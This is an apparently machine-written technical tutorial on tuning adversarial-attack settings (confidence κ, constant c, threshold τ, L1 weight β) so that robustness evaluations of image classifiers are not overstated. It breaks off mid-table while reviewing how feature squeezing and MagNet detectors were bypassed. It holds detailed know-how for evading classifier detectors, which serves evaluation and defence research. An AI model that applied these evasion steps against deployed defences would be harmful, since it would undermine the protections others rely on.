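# Tuning adversarial attack hyperparameters before claiming robustness

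## What an attack measures and why weak settings overstate robustness

An adversarial attack alters the input to a machine-learning model, usually very slightly, to make the model give a wrong answer. Researchers use such attacks mainly to test defences, which are ways of training or shielding a model. They run an attack against the defended model and report how often the model still answers correctly. Every attack has settings to choose, called hyperparameters, such as the number of steps it takes and the size of each step. With badly chosen settings, an attack fails on inputs where better settings would succeed, so the defence looks stronger than it is. Tuning an attack means searching for the settings that cause the most errors in the particular model being tested. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, so the definitions start there.

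### Images, logits and distances

An image classifier takes in pixel values and computes one number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. Suppose a photograph of a cat produces a logit of 7.1 for "cat", 5.4 for "dog" and less for every other class, so the correct class leads by 1.7. An attacker who alters the pixels enough to push this lead below zero changes the prediction.

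An adversarial example is an altered input that stays close to the original but gets a wrong label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which must produce a specific wrong label the attacker chose in advance.

A norm measures how close a perturbed input is to the original. Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1 and ten of them change by 0.1 each. The L0 norm counts the altered values, so it is 10. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes, 1.0. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, about 0.32, and the L∞ norm is the largest single change, 0.1. Changing just one value by 1.0 gives the same L1 norm but ten times the L∞ norm, so a perturbation that is small in one norm may be large in another.

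The radius ε is the largest perturbation an evaluation allows, measured in a stated norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, uses 8/255 in L∞ for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. Each colour value may therefore change by at most 8 steps on the usual 0–255 scale. For ImageNet's larger photographs, it uses 4/255. The field chose these values so that the perturbation should not change an image's true label.

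Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack, at a stated radius. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its goal. The two add up to one only if both cover the same inputs and the goal is any wrong label. Many evaluators attack only the images that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack, so their success rate has to be converted to get robust accuracy. For example, if a classifier is 90% accurate before the attack and then mislabels 40% of the images it had right, its robust accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%.

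### Fixed-radius and minimum-norm attacks

A fixed-radius attack searches for any misclassified input within a given radius of the original image. The best-known example is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from the original image or a random point nearby, computes how each pixel affects a loss (a score for how near the classifier is to a mistake), and moves the pixels one step in the direction that increases the loss. If the result falls outside the radius, the attack moves it back to the edge. It repeats these steps for as many iterations as the user has set.

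A gradient step takes two queries, one forward pass through the model to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute its gradient. A PGD run of 100 steps therefore takes 200 queries per image, and ten restarts from different random points take 2,000. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that compares attacks, counts queries because iterations are a poor measure of effort. Some attacks restart or run a small search over their own settings, so they make many passes where others make two.

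Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification and return its size. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) starts from one that shrinks its working radius whenever the current image fools the classifier and widens it otherwise.

From the distances that such an attack finds, a whole robustness curve follows without any further attacking. Imagine five images, all of which the classifier gets right when nobody has touched them, and suppose the attack finds adversarial examples at L2 distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5. At a radius of 0.5 the first two images fall and three survive, so robust accuracy is 60%. At 1.0 only the last survives, which makes 20%, and at 1.5 nothing does. In general:

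robust accuracy at radius ε = (number of inputs whose distance exceeds ε) ÷ (number of inputs)

An image that the classifier gets wrong from the start has distance zero, so the curve begins at ordinary accuracy. Each run of a fixed-radius attack gives one point on the curve. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) suggest a binary search over the radius for each image to fill in the rest with less computation. The full curve is worth computing because the curves of two models can cross, so the model that is more accurate at 8/255 may be less accurate at a larger radius.

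### A success is proof and a failure is not

If an attack returns an altered image that lies inside the radius and the classifier mislabels it, anyone can confirm this by measuring the distance and running the classifier once, and no later finding will undo it. When an attack returns nothing, there may be no adversarial example within the radius, or the search may have missed one because it stopped too early, used the wrong step size, or followed a loss that did not lead to it. The result looks the same either way. Mura and colleagues compare this to software testing, where a clean test run does not establish that a program has no bugs.

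Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The true figure counts the tested inputs for which no perturbation inside the radius produces a wrong label, while the measured figure counts those on which the attack failed. Every success shows that such a perturbation exists, but the attack can fail on an input that has one. Adding the successes of another configuration (another complete choice of the attack's settings) can only lower the bound or leave it unchanged. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) states that stronger attacks give a lower reported accuracy and a tighter bound. The same holds along a robustness curve, where each distance found is at least as large as the true minimum, so the measured curve lies on or above the real one.

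The bound applies only to the inputs tested, and a different sample of images would give a somewhat different figure. A successful attack is proof only if the model always gives the same answer to the same input, which is not true of defences that randomise their output.

Croce and colleagues note that computing a model's exact robustness to norm-bounded perturbations is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, which in practice rules it out for all but small models. Certification methods, which prove that no adversarial example exists within some radius of a given input, give a lower bound on robustness, but it is often very loose if the model was not trained with certification in mind. Most evaluations therefore rely on the upper bound that an attack gives, and their accuracy depends on how tight that bound is.

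Most mistakes an evaluator makes in setting up an attack raise the reported robustness, including using too few iterations, a bad step size or an unsuitable loss. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Frontiers* that high robust accuracy may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks used for the RobustBench rankings, gives no way to tell which.

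### Weak settings in published evaluations

An attack can fail simply because it takes too few steps or because its steps are too small. *Indicators of Attack Failure*, by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, points to two flawed evaluations of published defences that used only 7 and 10 steps of PGD, or 14 and 20 queries per run. As an example of small steps, with an L∞ radius of 8/255, ten steps of 0.5/255 from the original image can't change any pixel value by more than 5/255, so the attack never reaches the outer part of the region it is supposed to search.

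The resulting error can be very large. The 2019 paper *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack* compared a new attack with established ones on three image datasets. Every competing attack had cases where it gave a robust accuracy at least 50.4% higher than the new attack did, while the new attack's figure was never more than 5.0% above the best competing one. Someone who ran only one of the older attacks could therefore have called a model robust when it was not. The paper compared different algorithms rather than different settings of one algorithm, but in both cases the measured accuracy is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

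Mura and colleagues observe that many published evaluations run attacks at their default settings, although earlier work had shown that this can overestimate robustness. Carlini and colleagues explain that an attack's developers adapted its settings to the defences that existed at the time, so those settings may well work badly against a new defence. They say that different settings of the same attack can change its success rate by an order of magnitude. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) concludes that an attack's strength is always relative to a given defence.

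*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) provides evidence for this from outside image classification. The paper trains six defended agents, which learn by trial and error to collect reward, and attacks each with the same 432 configurations of one attack. The strongest 5% of configurations for each defence, about 22, overlapped little with those for the others, so the settings that hurt one defence most were mostly different from those that hurt another. This attack has to train its own model before it can be used, which makes it unusually sensitive to its settings, so the overlap may be lower than it would be for PGD on images. Still, it is hard to see how one fixed configuration could have compared those six agents fairly.

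### Counting each input once, at its worst

If no single configuration is best everywhere, the evaluator will run several and must decide how to combine their results. For example, an evaluator might run three configurations, A, B and C, at the same radius on ten images that the classifier labels correctly without an attack.

| Image | A | B | C | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | broken | – | – | broken |
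| 2 | broken | – | broken | broken |
| 3 | broken | – | – | broken |
| 4 | broken | broken | – | broken |
| 5 | – | broken | – | broken |
| 6 | – | broken | broken | broken |
| 7 | – | – | broken | broken |
| 8 | – | – | – | – |
| 9 | – | – | – | – |
| 10 | – | – | – | – |
| Broken | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Unbroken | 6 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 70% | 70% | 30% |

The three configurations have 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 successes in total. Images 2, 4 and 6 were each broken by two configurations, so three of those successes are duplicates, and the attacks broke seven distinct images. An author who reports only the strongest configuration will publish a robust accuracy of 60%, but the attacks already found adversarial examples for seven of the ten images, so robust accuracy is at most 30%.

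Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls the per-input count "attack bundling" and shows how much reporting only the strongest single attack can understate the error rate. Suppose there are n examples and n attacks, and each attack breaks a different example and no other. Every attack then has an error rate of 1/n, while the true error rate is 100%. With a hundred attacks, the table would show 99% robust accuracy when the true figure is 0%.

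In practice, the gap between the strongest single attack and the per-input figure is usually smaller. In Goodfellow's demonstration on handwritten digits, a PGD run of 1,000 small steps was stronger than one of 40 larger steps, and bundling the two with random noise was only slightly stronger than the long run alone. Carlini and colleagues also say that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the per-input figure, but they still recommend reporting the latter, which requires no further runs. Random restarts can be treated the same way, with ten starting points counted as ten attacks. For minimum-norm attacks, the equivalent is to keep the smallest distance that any configuration found for each image.

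The per-input count assumes an attacker who can try many attacks and keep the best. This is reasonable for someone with a copy of the model, but less so for someone who has a few seconds to act or whose account the service will close after a handful of odd requests.

### What the attacker knows

In an oblivious attack, the attacker works on the undefended model without knowing that a defence exists. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses the term in this sense. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack with that knowledge. Carlini and Wagner ran both against a network that Grosse and colleagues had trained to put adversarial images of digits into a separate class. The network flagged 98.5% of the adversarial images made on the undefended model. When Carlini and Wagner ran the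 same attack algorithm directly on the defended network, every attempt produced an image that the network both mislabelled and failed to flag, and the average L2 distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

Tuning does not make an attack adaptive. An oblivious attack still targets the wrong model even if an evaluator sweeps hundreds of configurations. Pintor and colleagues describe evaluators doing this by accident when they run a standard attack that ignores a detector or a non-differentiable component, and so in effect attack a substitute for the defended system. An oblivious attack that succeeds exposes a serious weakness in the defence, but one that fails provides very little evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to such an attacker a bare minimum that in no way suggests the defence will withstand others.

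### Settings of the attack and settings of the training

In this literature, "hyperparameter" can also mean a training setting. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) varies the learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size used to train a model. Lowering the learning rate improved robustness by up to 64% against adversarial examples made on a substitute model, and raising it improved robustness by up to 28% against attacks that query the target model. Changing training settings produces a different model with a different true robustness, whereas changing an attack's settings changes only the measurement of the same model.

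The two are easiest to confuse in adversarial training, the standard defence, which uses an attack to generate the adversarial examples it trains the model on. Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, found that its effectiveness depends heavily on a few of the defence's settings and that no single choice of them works everywhere. Carlini and colleagues warn against reusing the training attack, with the same settings, for the evaluation. The model may have adapted to that attack during training, for instance by making its gradients useless to it, so the measured robustness is likely to be too high.

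## What the confidence, weighting and threshold parameters do

The attacks introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) and a later variant of them have four settings between them besides step count and step size: the confidence κ, the trade-off constant c, the threshold τ and the L1 weight β. Carlini and Wagner designed their attacks to test defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on every image, with or without distillation.

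### The L2 attack and its hinge

Given an image x and a wrong class chosen as the target, the L2 attack looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where

f(x′) = max(largest logit of any other class − logit of the target class, −κ)

The first term is the squared L2 size of the perturbation. The second is positive while any other class has a higher logit than the target, and it falls as that gap narrows. Once the target's logit is the highest by κ, f stays at −κ and its gradient is zero. In this flat region, called the hinge, only the distance term has a gradient, and it pulls the image back towards the original. An untargeted attack replaces the difference above with the correct class's logit minus the largest wrong-class logit, and is otherwise the same.

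Pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner ensure this by optimising a free variable w and setting each pixel to (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which cannot leave that range.

A toy classifier makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 logits, the attacker may change a single pixel, and raising that pixel by δ lowers the lead by 40δ. The margin is then 2 − 40δ, and an untargeted attack minimises

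δ² + c · max(2 − 40δ, −κ)

Before the hinge, the slope of this expression is 2δ − 40c, so the distance term and the attack term balance at δ = 20c. The hinge itself lies at δ = (2 + κ)/40. The attack ends at whichever of these two values is smaller. With κ = 0 it has to reach δ = 0.05, which takes a c of at least 0.0025. With κ = 10 it has to reach δ = 0.3, and c must be at least 0.015. (A margin of exactly zero is a tie, which counts as a success here to keep the numbers round.)

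For a starting lead m and a gradient g, the same algebra gives

smallest sufficient c = 2(m + κ) / g²

No single value of c can suit every image, because m and g vary between images. The required value also depends on the scale of the logits. If a defence divides every logit by 10,000, the predictions and the perturbation needed to change them stay the same, but with κ = 0 the required c rises from 0.0025 to 25.

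### Searching for c

Carlini and Wagner found that the best c is usually the smallest one at which the attack succeeds. They tried values from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best they could get with any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. They searched for the smallest successful c with a modified binary search of 20 steps, each a complete attack of 10,000 iterations.

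Suppose the search starts at c = 0.001 and multiplies c by ten after each failure. After its first success, it always tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded. Nine steps on the toy classifier go as follows.

| Step | c, with κ = 0 | Final margin | c, with κ = 10 | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1.2, fails | 0.001 | 1.2, fails |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0, succeeds | 0.01 | −6, fails |
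| 3 | 0.0055 | 0, succeeds | 0.1 | −10, succeeds |
| 4 | 0.00325 | 0, succeeds | 0.055 | −10, succeeds |
| 5 | 0.00213 | 0.3, fails | 0.0325 | −10, succeeds |
| 6 | 0.00269 | 0, succeeds | 0.0213 | −10, succeeds |
| 7 | 0.00241 | 0.08, fails | 0.0156 | −10, succeeds |
| 8 | 0.00255 | 0, succeeds | 0.0128 | −8.3, fails |
| 9 | 0.00248 | 0.02, fails | 0.0142 | −9.4, fails |

At step 2 with κ = 10, the classifier gives a wrong label by a margin of 6 logits, but the search must count the run as a failure because that margin is below κ. If it accepted any wrong label, it would lower c to 0.0025 and return δ = 0.05, and κ would have no effect. Anyone who sweeps κ with unfamiliar code should therefore check that the margins of the returned images grow with κ.

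The number of steps in the search also matters. The defence that divides its logits by 10,000 needs c = 25, but a five-step search from 0.001 tries only 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, so it reports that the image has no adversarial example. Published settings for the "Carlini-Wagner attack" vary. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) uses nine steps from 0.001 with 1,000 iterations each, while MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* defaults to five steps from 0.01. If a paper names the attack but omits these numbers, readers can't tell which configuration it used.

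In the toy example every sufficient c leads to the same δ, but a large c still does harm because of the path the optimiser takes. With plain gradient descent and a step size of 0.01, c = 1 moves the pixel to 0.4 on the first iteration, eight times as far as necessary. The distance term then pulls it back by only 2% per iteration, so the attack takes about a hundred iterations to get close to 0.05. If it stops after ten, it returns 0.33. The problem is worse for a network with thousands of pixels, because the first steps also fix the direction. Carlini and Wagner observe that a large c makes these steps greedy, following whatever lowers f fastest and ignoring distance.

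Running too few iterations also raises the minimum c that works. With ten iterations at the same step size, the toy attack needs a c of at least 0.0137 rather than 0.0025, because a smaller value does not move the pixel far enough in ten iterations. According to the comments in *l0 attack*, part of Carlini's released code, too few iterations require a large step size and produce poor results.

The choice of loss determines whether any good c exists. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f on MNIST, including one that used the difference between logits, as above, and one that used the difference between softmax probabilities. With randomly chosen target classes, the logit version succeeded on 100% of images and the probability version on 44%. They trace the failure of two related losses to the shape of the softmax. The average gradient is about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image, where changing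 the pixels barely affects the target's probability, and about 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A c large enough to change the image at the start is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large near the decision boundary. For one of those two losses, the average c that worked was a million.

### When to raise the confidence

κ should be zero for a direct attack on a plain classifier with no detector. Raising it to 10 in the toy example moves the returned image from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.3. An evaluator measuring robust accuracy at a radius of 0.1 would count this image as robust, although the attack found a successful perturbation before moving to a larger one.

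A higher κ helps when the image has to stay adversarial under conditions that the attack did not optimise against. The usual case is transfer, where an attacker makes the image on one model and uses it on another. Suppose the second model's logit for the correct class is 3 higher than the first model's, so its margin is 5 − 40δ. The image made with κ = 0 has δ = 0.05, which leaves a margin of 3 on the second model. The image made with κ = 3 has δ = 0.125, which is just enough to bring that margin to 0.

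Chen and colleagues measured how κ affects transfer on MNIST by making images on an undefended network and testing them on a distilled one. At κ = 0, few images transferred. The Carlini-Wagner attack did best at κ = 40, with a success rate of nearly 88%, and their own attack reached nearly 99% at κ = 50. Raising κ too far lowered the rate again because the optimiser could no longer find an image with the required margin. The toy example has a similar limit. Its one pixel can change by at most 1, which lowers the margin to −38, so at κ = 40 the search fails for every c, even though a change of 0.05 is enough for a wrong label.

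More iterations and search steps generally make the attack more effective but slower. Carlini (2016) states in *nn robust attacks*, the released code for these attacks, that every setting makes the attack strictly more effective in one direction and more efficient in the other, but this describes κ poorly. An intermediate κ works best when images must transfer, and zero is best when the only aim is the smallest perturbation.

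Because κ is measured in logits, a value that suits one model may have little effect on another. Carlini and Wagner found that the total absolute size of the logits averaged 5.8 on an undistilled network and 482 on a network distilled at a temperature of 100. If the toy classifier's logits were a hundred times larger, its margin would be 200 − 4,000δ, and a confidence of 10 would move the attack only from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.0525. Getting the same effect as before would require κ = 1,000. It is sensible to base the range for κ on the margins that the model under attack gives to ordinary images, because values copied from another paper may all fall outside that range.

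### The L∞ attack and its threshold

For perturbations measured by their largest single change, Carlini and Wagner got very poor results by simply replacing ‖δ‖₂² with ‖δ‖∞. The L∞ norm depends only on the pixel that has changed most, so its gradient is zero for all the others. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499, the penalty reduces the first change but does nothing to stop the second from growing. On the next iteration the two switch roles, and the attack oscillates between them without making progress.

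Their solution penalises every pixel whose change exceeds a threshold τ:

c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The paper prints δᵢ without the absolute value, which taken literally would penalise only pixels that get brighter. The threshold τ starts at 1, where it restricts nothing. After each run, if every change is below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and runs again from the image it has just found. Otherwise it stops. The attack starts c at a very low value, doubles it after each failure, and gives up once c passes a fixed limit.

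To see τ at work, add a second pixel to the toy classifier, one that affects the margin forty times less:

margin = 2 − 40δ₁ − δ₂

Only changes larger than τ are penalized, so any positive c works as long as τ is large enough. The smallest L∞ perturbation that removes the lead raises both pixels by 2/41, or 0.0488. After 28 reductions τ is 0.0523 and the attack still succeeds. The next reduction lowers τ to 0.0471, and raising both pixels by that amount leaves a margin of 0.07. The value of c now affects the result for the first time. Each unit by which pixel 1 exceeds τ lowers the objective by 40c but adds a penalty of 1, so pixel 1 stays at the threshold until c passes 1/40, or 0.025. Starting from 0.001, c passes that value after five doublings. Pixel 1 then exceeds the threshold, and the attack stops and keeps its earlier result.

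The factor of 0.9 limits how precisely this attack can measure a distance. For example, an image's true minimum distance might be 0.031, just inside the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, or 0.0314. The attack succeeds at τ = 0.0343 and fails at the next level, 0.0309. The image it returns may contain changes of up to 0.0343, which puts it outside the radius, so the evaluator wrongly records the classifier as robust on this image. A factor of 0.99 would mostly remove this error but require about ten times as many levels.

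### The elastic-net attack

Chen and colleagues add a third term to the L2 objective and call the result EAD, for elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks:

c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

In statistics, an "elastic net" penalty combines L1 and L2 norms. Setting β = 0 removes the L1 term and leaves the Carlini-Wagner L2 objective. The L1 term penalizes each pixel in proportion to its change, even when the change is tiny, whereas the squared L2 term barely penalizes tiny changes. A larger β therefore concentrates the perturbation in fewer pixels, each of which changes more.

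In each iteration, EAD first takes an ordinary gradient step on c · f + ‖δ‖₂², which gives a provisional value for every pixel. If that value differs from the original pixel by β or less, the attack restores the original. If it differs by more, the attack moves it towards the original by β and clips it to the range from 0 to 1. Lu and colleagues describe this as removing changes to pixels that matter little to the attack and shrinking the changes to those that matter.

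The shrinkage step is essential for β to have much effect. When Chen and colleagues optimised the same objective through the tanh substitution, raising β from 0 to 0.01 on MNIST reduced the average L1 distance only from 22.46 to 22.27. With the shrinkage step, the same change reduced it from 22.63 to 13.56. An evaluator who swept β with the tanh substitution would wrongly conclude that it makes no difference.

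An EAD run finds many successful images and uses a decision rule to choose which one to return. Under the elastic-net rule, it returns the image with the smallest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², and under the L1 rule, the one with the smallest ‖δ‖₁. On the two-pixel classifier, suppose a run finds two perturbations that remove the lead. The first changes only pixel 1, by 0.05. The second, which is the smallest in L2, changes pixel 1 by 0.04997 and pixel 2 by 0.00125. Their L1 sizes are 0.0500 and 0.0512, so EAD returns the first under the L1 rule, whatever the value of β. Under the elastic-net rule, it returns the first when β is 0.01 and the second when β is 0.0001.

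On MNIST with random target classes, Chen and colleagues obtained these average distances:

| β | Decision rule | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | elastic-net | 22.63 | 1.953 | 0.512 |
| 0.001 | elastic-net | 17.40 | 2.001 | 0.594 |
| 0.001 | L1 | 14.11 | 2.211 | 0.768 |
| 0.01 | elastic-net | 13.56 | 2.395 | 0.852 |
| 0.01 | L1 | 11.69 | 2.680 | 0.970 |

Every row has an attack success rate of 100%, so the success rate can't be used to choose β or the rule. For a minimum-norm attack on a classifier without a detector, the evaluator has to compare distances in the norm used in the final claim. Someone who reports robustness at an L2 radius but uses the L1 rule discards images the attack found that are closer in L2, and so overstates the robustness.

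Increasing the L1 weight, β, can increase the L1 distance. On CIFAR-10 under the L1 rule, the average L1 distance rose from 5.15 at β = 0.005 to 6.57 at β = 0.05. Chen and colleagues attribute this to excessive shrinking and thresholding.

### Why the settings cannot be tuned one at a time

In the two-pixel example, the effect of β = 0.01 depends on κ and on the step size. At the exact minimum of the EAD objective, regardless of how the attack reaches it, a pixel with gradient g moves only if c · g exceeds β. Pixel 2 has a gradient of 1, so it moves only if the attack needs a c above 0.01. A c of 0.00275 is enough to reach the hinge when κ = 0, so pixel 2 stays where it is, but κ = 10 requires a c of about 0.0152, and pixel 2 starts to move. To keep it still at κ = 10, β would have to be at least 0.0154.

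The published algorithm's result differs from this exact minimum because its shrinkage threshold is β, whereas the textbook version uses the step size times β. At a step size of 0.01, the first gradient step raises pixel 1 by 0.4c. The shrinkage step cancels this change unless it exceeds 0.01, so pixel 1 does not move until c passes 0.025, and pixel 2 does not move until c passes 1. With a constant step size and no momentum, the published algorithm behaves as if the L1 weight were β divided by the step size, which here is 1 rather than 0.01.

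| Two-pixel example | c needed, κ = 0 | Change in pixel 2 | c needed, κ = 10 | Change in pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0012 | 0.015 | 0.0075 |
| β = 0.01, exact minimum | 0.0028 | 0 | 0.0152 | 0.0026 |
| β = 0.01, published shrinkage step | 0.0275 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

Suppose an evaluator tunes these settings in turn, starting with c. With κ = 0 and β = 0, the best value of c is about 0.0025, so the evaluator fixes it at 0.003 to be safe. At this c, the distance term stops the attack at δ = 0.06 however high κ is. The attack returns the same image for κ = 1, 10 and 40, and the evaluator concludes that κ does not matter. The evaluator then tries β = 0.01. The provisional change in pixel 1 is 0.0012, the shrinkage step cancels it on every iteration, and the attack returns the original image. The evaluator concludes that β = 0 is best, but this conclusion and the one about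 κ both result from fixing c at 0.003.

Step size causes a similar problem. If an evaluator halves it to make the attack more careful, the effective L1 weight at β = 0.01 doubles, and pixel 1 moves only when c is above 0.05. EAD as published also reduces its step size during a run, so the effective weight grows.

Repeating the search over c for every combination of κ and β, as Chen and colleagues do, and treating a change in step size as a change in β avoids this problem. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, follow the same practice. They used nine search steps on c at each confidence and reached high success rates against a detector that had resisted these attacks at κ = 10. This takes a lot of computation, since every combination requires nine full runs per image.

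### Weights for fooling a classifier and a detector together

Some defences add a detector that tries to reject adversarial images before anyone acts on the label. An adaptive attack then has two conditions to meet: the classifier must give a wrong label and the detector must let the image through. In their study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner broke all of them by choosing a suitable attack loss for each. The simplest such loss adds a term for the detector, with its own weight w:

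‖δ‖₂² + c · (classifier loss) + w · (detector loss)

The two-pixel classifier can have a detector too. Suppose the detector computes the score −0.5 + 20δ₁ − 20δ₂ and flags any image that scores above zero, which happens when pixel 1 has risen by at least 0.025 more than pixel 2. The detector loss is this score or zero, whichever is larger, and κ is zero. Minimising the whole expression exactly for four pairs of weights gives:

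| c | w | δ₁ | δ₂ | Margin | Detector score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0012 | 0 | 0.47 | wrong label, flagged |
| 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0497 | 0.0115 | 0 | 0.26 | wrong label, flagged |
| 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.0433 | 0.0183 | 0.25 | 0 | correct label, not flagged |
| 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.0494 | 0.0244 | 0 | 0 | wrong label, not flagged |

If the weight on the detector is too low, the attack fools the classifier but the detector catches it. In the third row that weight is high enough, but c = 0.003 is no longer enough, as it was for the classifier alone, because the detector term limits the change to pixel 1. The attack succeeds only when c is at least 0.0036 and w is at least 0.0023. The L2 distance then rises from 0.050 to 0.055, so the detector makes the attack only slightly harder. An evaluator who stopped at any of the first three rows would have concluded that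 the detector gave complete protection.

Under exact minimisation, any pair of weights above both thresholds works, however large, but a real attack takes finite steps. Pixel 1 gets a push of 40c from the classifier term and −20w from the detector term, so whenever both terms are active and w is more than twice c, it moves against the classifier term. The attack then zigzags along the detector's boundary and may run out of iterations before it changes the label. Equal weights also don't mean equal influence, because logits may be in the tens while a detector returns a probability or a distance in thousandths. It helps to record which of the two conditions each failed image missed. If nearly all the failures missed the same one, the attack needs more weight on that term, and the result is weak evidence about the defence.

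The L1 weight β also interferes here because it suppresses changes to pixel 2, which hardly affects the classifier but gets the image past the detector. With β = 0.01 and the published shrinkage step at a constant step size of 0.01, the attack needs c of about 0.052 and w of about 0.050, roughly 15 and 22 times the values needed without β. Tuning β on the undefended classifier would not reveal this problem, because β did no harm there.

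Lu and colleagues saw both kinds of failure while varying only the confidence κ. They attacked MagNet, a defence with a detector, which rejects images unlike the training data, and a reformer, which alters the remaining images to resemble that data before the classifier sees them. Their attack was oblivious to the defence, so its loss had no detector term. At low κ the reformer restored the correct label, and at high κ the detector caught the image. On MNIST the defence was weakest at κ between 10 and 20, where the reformer was losing its effect and the detector was not yet effective. Tuning κ can therefore partly replace weighting a detector term, but changing κ affects both the reformer and the detector, and there may not be a value that defeats both.

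### The same letters in other attacks

These symbols are not standard, and a value copied from one paper into another attack's code may set an unrelated parameter. In the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which changes pixels two at a time, β measures how much a pair of pixels affects the classes other than the target. The attack computes this β, so nobody tunes it. In HO-FMN, the tuned minimum-norm attack from the previous section, β and τ are coefficients of the optimiser. Adam, the optimiser that Carlini and Wagner use, also has two coefficients called β₁ and β₂, so one configuration file may contain three betas with different meanings.

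The letter c is riskier because different attacks can use it to weight opposite sides of the same trade-off. The first optimisation attack on neural networks, by Szegedy and colleagues, minimises the loss plus c times the squared distance. A large c therefore favours a small perturbation in that attack, but it favours a wrong label in the Carlini-Wagner attacks. An evaluator who reuses a range of values from one attack in another without checking the formula may search in the wrong direction.

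## Two defences that failed when confidence and the L1 weight were swept

In 2017 two research groups published defences that detected or repaired most adversarial images made with the Carlini-Wagner attack. Within a year, other researchers got past both defences with the same attack or its elastic-net variant, EAD, mainly by changing the confidence κ and the L1 weight β. They used no knowledge of the defences. Neither defence matters much now, but the published figures show how much of the apparent robustness came from the attack's settings.

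### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, built a detector on the observation that an image contains far more detail than a classifier needs to label it. The detector simplifies ("squeezes") the image, runs the classifier on both versions and compares the predictions. The predictions should nearly agree for an ordinary image, but squeezing often removes an adversarial perturbation, which makes them differ.

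The defence used three kinds of squeezer. Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel to fewer levels. At 1 bit, each pixel becomes black or white depending on which side of 0.5 it lies, which wipes out small changes spread over many pixels. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, which removes large changes to isolated pixels. Non-local smoothing averages similar patches from a wider area.

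The joint detector measures the L1 distance between the softmax output for the original image and the output for each squeezed copy. Its score is the largest of these distances, which can range from 0 to 2, and it flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of ordinary images in their training sample exceeded it. The resulting thresholds were 0.0029 on MNIST and 1.1402 on CIFAR-10. Against standard attacks that were not designed to evade the defence, the detector caught 98% of the successful adversarial images on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10.

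A two-class example shows why κ matters here. Suppose the attack leaves the wrong class ahead by exactly κ logits, and squeezing changes the difference by 12 logits in favour of the correct class.

| κ | Wrong class's lead after squeezing | Score | At threshold 0.0029 | At threshold 1.1402 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2 | 1.76 | flagged | flagged |
| 15 | 3 | 0.095 | flagged | not flagged |
| 20 | 8 | 0.0007 | not flagged | not flagged |
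| 40 | 28 | almost 0 | not flagged | not flagged |

At κ = 20 and above, the classifier assigns the wrong label a probability close to 1 both before and after squeezing, so the two softmax outputs are nearly identical. Squeezing still reduces the logit margin by as much as it did at κ = 10.

### Raising κ against feature squeezing

Sharma and Chen took the trained classifiers and the detector thresholds from the original work and sampled 100 images from each dataset. They started at κ = 10, the value in the defence's own evaluation, and raised it. For EAD they set β to 0.01 on MNIST and 0.001 on CIFAR-10. The untargeted attacks gave these results, with distances averaged over the successful images:

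| Dataset | κ | Carlini-Wagner success | Mean L2 | EAD success | Mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 24% | 2.29 |
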